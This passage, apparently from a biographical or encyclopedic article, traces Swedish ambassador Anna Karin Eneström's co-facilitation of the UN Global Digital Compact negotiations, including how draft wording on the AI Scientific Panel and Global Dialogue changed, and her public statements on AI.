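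On 17 October, Eneström told an ITU working group on information-society policy and the development goals that the brief presented "the UN perspective", but that it was "up to the Member States to agree what to take onboard" (Eneström, 2023, *Remarks from Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström*). Just before this, she had recalled Guterres's proposal that the Compact should come out of a process involving all stakeholders, and said that she could not emphasise this enough.

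The two points are compatible, but they limit stakeholders to trying to influence a text that governments would decide on. This was also useful for a co-facilitator to say, because governments had insisted in 2021 on considering Guterres's proposals themselves, and some might have resisted a negotiation that seemed to start from his answers. Eneström told the working group that she and Milambo planned to visit Geneva in December and open the negotiations early in the new year.

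## The 2024 negotiations and her public statements on AI

On 15 December 2023, the President of the General Assembly sent member states a road map from Eneström and Milambo (Francis, 2023). They planned to consult in February and March 2024, write a zero draft, and then negotiate it with governments before the Summit of the Future in September.

### From the road map to the drafts

The co-facilitators heard governments on 12 February and stakeholders on 13 February, then both again on 29 February and 1 March, according to the United Nations timeline. For the second round they circulated an outline of "possible structural elements", without proposed wording. In *Possible elements of the Global Digital Compact outlined by co-facilitators*, CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, listed the outline's four areas of commitment: the digital divide, a safe online space, data governance,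 and the governance of emerging technologies, including AI. Written comments were due by 8 March. In April Eneström and Milambo (2024) wrote that they had received more than 550 inputs, on behalf of over 6,000 entities.

The United Nations zero draft, dated 1 April, had five objectives, which were the four areas of the outline plus inclusion in the digital economy. Its many numerical targets included internet access of at least 10 megabits per second everywhere, basic digital skills for 80 per cent of women and men, and $100 million for a new AI fund that would start in 2025. The co-facilitators presented the draft on 5 April and scheduled a first reading, in which delegations comment on the text, for 12 April and 2–3 May, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch No.4* (2024) recorded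 that Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, welcomed the draft as a "comprehensive roadmap".

In April the co-facilitators discussed internet access, trade, network security and AI governance in Beijing, according to the Zambia Mission's *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators visited China in April 2024* (2024), which does not report what either side said. On 8 May they were in Addis Ababa for a meeting on data at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, which Gatete now headed. More than 50 African experts and officials took part, and one panel reviewed the data provisions of the zero draft (United Nations University's *Global Digital Compact in Addis Ababa*). The next draft, a week later, added a request for talks on an international framework for data governance. It is not known whether the Addis Ababa meeting influenced this addition.

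That draft, Rev 1, came out on 15 May, and governments reviewed it on 6–7 and 20–21 June. Rev 2 followed on 26 June. The co-facilitators wanted consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's July meeting on the development goals, and had reserved 3 July for extra consultations, according to a letter that Lucien (2024) forwarded to an internet governance mailing list.

### How the wording on the AI bodies changed

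The clauses on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are a good example of how the text changed. The table compares them in the zero draft, the United Nations' Rev 1, Rev 2 and *GDC Rev 3* (2024), and the adopted Compact.

| Text | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months, with early warning "as necessary" | Annual, with experts from governments, companies, civil society and academia |
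| Rev 1, 15 May | Covers other emerging technologies too; reports at no set interval; no early warning | An annual "Contact Group" of government experts |
| Rev 2, 26 June | AI only; annual reports; balanced geographic representation | Annual dialogue of member states, informed by the Panel's reports |
| Rev 3, 11 July | No duty to issue reports | Governments and all stakeholders; no set interval; "could be informed" by the Panel |
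| Adopted, 22 September | As in Rev 3 | As in Rev 3, but with no mention of the Panel |

Successive drafts narrowed the Panel's duty to report, partly restored it, and then removed it. The early warning system was the first part to be cut, although the South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, had called the idea timely. By July the Panel's remaining task was to promote "scientific understanding" through assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) pointed out that, until Rev 2, the general aims of the AI chapter had included scientific *consensus*. Understanding is a much weaker aim, because consensus would have meant working towards a common position among scientists.

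The clause on the Dialogue also lost its references to safety over successive drafts. In the zero draft, Eneström and Milambo wanted the Dialogue to promote standards on non-military AI safety that governments had developed through their AI safety summits. Under Rev 1, government experts would still exchange good practices on AI safety. From Rev 2 onwards, the clause referred only to AI governance, though safety remained elsewhere in the chapter, for example in a call for technical standards.

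Rev 3 let stakeholders back into a dialogue that the two previous drafts had reserved for governments. The drafts do not show which delegations asked for each change.

### Governments break the silence twice

The co-facilitators put Rev 3 under a silence procedure on 12 July. It drew more than ten objections, including from the EU, the United States, Russia and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), by the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, dates the objections to 17 July. However, Veni Markovski of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, wrote at the time that the deadline was three o'clock on 16 July.

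The objections came from opposing sides. Western governments criticised the chapters on data, AI and follow-up for proposing new institutions and processes, and wanted stronger support for the Internet Governance Forum. Markovski's list of contested paragraphs also included the commitment to refrain from internet shutdowns. Only paragraphs that had drawn objections were open for renegotiation.

The co-facilitators tried again with Rev 4, dated 27 August, and gave governments until the afternoon of 29 August to object. This time India, Eritrea, Iran and other members of the Group of 77 objected, as did Russia, mainly to references to human rights and to the condemnation of internet shutdowns (DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024)). The two failed attempts were less serious than they look, because delegations also broke silence on the other two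 Summit texts that summer, objecting to twenty paragraphs of the Declaration on Future Generations (IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024)).

Eneström and Milambo then made two small changes and sent the Assembly's President a text dated 6 September. They weakened the sentence on shutdowns and replaced "abuse" with "exploitation" in another paragraph, according to messages in the mailing-list thread *Latest on GDC* (Alexander, 2024). In the same thread, Justin Fair, a US State Department official, wrote that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were focusing on the Pact for the Future. The new President, Philemon Yang, reappointed both co-facilitators on 10 September (United Nations, *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session*). On 20 September he circulated the Pact with the Compact annexed.

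The last obstacle came at the Summit on 22 September, when Russia proposed amending the Pact to state that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, without a vote (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, 2024). China abstained on the motion but welcomed the Compact the next day.

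### What the Compact says about AI

In the Compact, member states committed to creating two new bodies within the UN. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with regionally balanced membership, will assess the technology's impact, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research networks. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance will bring together governments and stakeholders. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reproduces both commitments.

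Neither commitment includes a power to regulate, inspect or stop an AI system. The Panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue meets "in the margins" of other UN conferences, which saves money but makes it one event among many. States left the composition of the Panel and the working methods of both bodies to a later negotiation. The Compact applies only "in the non-military domain", so its principles do not cover AI in weapons.

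The commitment also omits the link between the Panel and the Dialogue. The link was still in Rev 3, and the co-facilitators reported only two unrelated changes after Rev 4, so it was most likely removed in August. The Dialogue may still take up the Panel's findings, but the commitment does not require it to.

### What Eneström said about AI in 2024

In her first known remarks on AI in 2024, Eneström told an ITU working group on 1 February that she hoped for an agreement that would help countries "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of digital technology, and she named fast-moving AI as part of this (Eneström (2024), in *Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact, Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström*). She did not say which benefits or risks she meant, and most of the statement was about procedure.

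She spoke again on 19 September, three days before the Summit, on a panel at the Carnegie Council with Milambo, ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin, and Vilas Dhar, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. Asked about digital cooperation, she said she was still optimistic because of the work already going on in the UN, eighteen months of talks that she called "truly inclusive", and a real need for an agreement. She said digital tools, including AI, could narrow inequalities or widen them, and that governments faced this choice now.

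She also said, crediting Bogdan-Martin, that digital tools could "push the implementation of the SDGs by 70 percent". Bogdan-Martin put it differently a few minutes later, saying that AI could help speed up progress on 70 per cent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals. Her figure is the share of targets AI might help with, not how much faster states would reach them.

Eneström said that the Scientific Panel "has to be truly scientific and inclusive" and that its discussions had to be linked to policy decisions by member states and others. She acknowledged that the proposal for the Panel built heavily on the work of the UN's advisory body. Her call for a link to policy decisions is the most specific view on AI governance in her remarks, but the adopted text does little to ensure that link.

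In response to a question from the audience, she said that people discussing AI easily forget its effect on the climate because they see all the advantages. She said the co-facilitators had noticed this early in the talks and had therefore made the environment one of the Compact's twelve principles. She mentioned energy consumption and called it "a true discussion that we need to follow up".

Another member of the audience asked the co-facilitators what they had lost in the negotiation. Milambo named a dashboard for tracking progress, probably a version of the online portal in the zero draft. Eneström first said that they had not lost anything else, then corrected herself:

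- They had wanted "really concrete commitments that were also measureable", and had to let some of these go.
- They had wanted a more ambitious document from the beginning.
- She was still proud that they had kept the ambition, and thought that the follow-up section would keep the Compact from ending up on a bookshelf.

The drafts support her first point. Rev 2 dropped the target for internet speed and the $100 million figure for the AI fund, and Rev 3 replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation viewed the Compact more favorably than she did, calling its objectives "quantifiable and measurable".

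None of these statements concerns catastrophic risk or the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems. She came closest in her last answer at the Carnegie Council, when she said that human control over AI was in the document. But she was replying to a question about ethics, and went on to connect the subject with military uses and other parts of the Pact. In the 2023 United Nations issues paper, she and Gatete had treated AI's rapid progress mainly as evidence of how far technology can shape the way people learn, communicate and work. Rev 1 contained a line about "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", but that was wording for governments to negotiate.

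### Criticism and the co-facilitators' answers

Stakeholders most often complained that governments had shut them out when the text mattered most. On 19 July, three days after states had objected to Rev 3, civil society groups wrote that it was still not public, unlike earlier revisions (ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024)). The DNS Research Federation (2024) described the wider internet community as "entirely blind" to what governments disagreed about. Many stakeholders received Rev 4 unofficially, when Fiona Alexander (2024) of American University posted a copy that several people had sent her.

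No direct reply to the July letter is known. In February, Eneström had explained that governments should listen to stakeholders while the co-facilitators consulted, but that "the negotiation will be conducted with Member States". She had also promised to look for ways to keep stakeholders involved. Stakeholders had four short online sessions starting in April, the last on 22 August, five days before Rev 4. The first lasted ninety minutes, and speakers for coalitions had three minutes and everyone else two, if time allowed.

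This makes her September description of the process too favorable. At the Carnegie Council she said that civil society and companies had been "on equal footing with the Member States" in the 2023 deep dives. They could speak at those meetings, though some had complained about when and for how long, and they had no such standing in the negotiation that followed. In a letter of 19 August, the Internet Governance Forum (2024) wrote that the procedure had been challenging for all stakeholders but praised the co-facilitators' good faith and diligence.

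The foundation ICT4Peace thought the zero draft needed a mechanism to hold states accountable for their digital conduct. The co-facilitators did not answer this directly, but Milambo later pointed out that they had kept a high-level review and a progress report. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation found that the human rights wording had become vaguer over successive drafts. Subscribers to the mailing list where Alexander had posted Rev 4 worried that the term "non-military" might let governments set aside the Compact's principles whenever they invoked security. Eneström's only known comment on this subject was that other parts of the Pact dealt with military questions.

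The researcher Alison Gillwald regretted that parts on climate change had been cut, according to TechCentral (2024), a South African news site. Negotiators kept the environmental principle but removed its sentence about energy use and carbon emissions, the subject that Eneström said people forget. Gillwald still considered the agreement a "peg in the ground" from which to make progress.

The co-facilitators responded to governments' criticism by redrafting the text. They weakened the sentence on internet shutdowns after some governments objected to its wording. Because some Western governments disliked new institutions, the co-facilitators gave the AI bodies fewer duties than in the April draft, but kept the bodies in the text.

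### Why the Compact is not a statement of her views

Eneström and Milambo drafted the Compact for 193 governments, and the text changed whenever enough of them objected, so it should not be read as her own position on AI. She has said that the result was less ambitious than she had wanted. The zero draft is not a statement of her opinion either. She and Milambo wrote it after two rounds of consultation, as an opening offer that states might accept, and the idea for the Scientific Panel came largely from the UN's advisory body.

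The Compact is not Sweden's position either. The EU, which includes Sweden, was among those that broke silence on Rev 3, a draft that Sweden's own ambassador had put forward. At the Summit, Deputy Prime Minister Ebba Busch, speaking for the government, said that Sweden was advocating a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a "Capacity Building Fund" for AI (UNRIC's *Sweden*), although the co-facilitators had taken the fund out of the draft in July. Only what Eneström said under her own name can be attributed to her.

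### The talks on the Panel and the Dialogue

On 8 November 2024 Yang appointed Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain to negotiate the details of both AI bodies, according to the United Nations list. They held their first consultation on 17 January 2025 and issued a zero draft on 19 March (United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*). By 17 July they were on their fourth revision (CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a Panel of forty experts and scheduled meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026. The first high-level review of the Compact is due in 2027.
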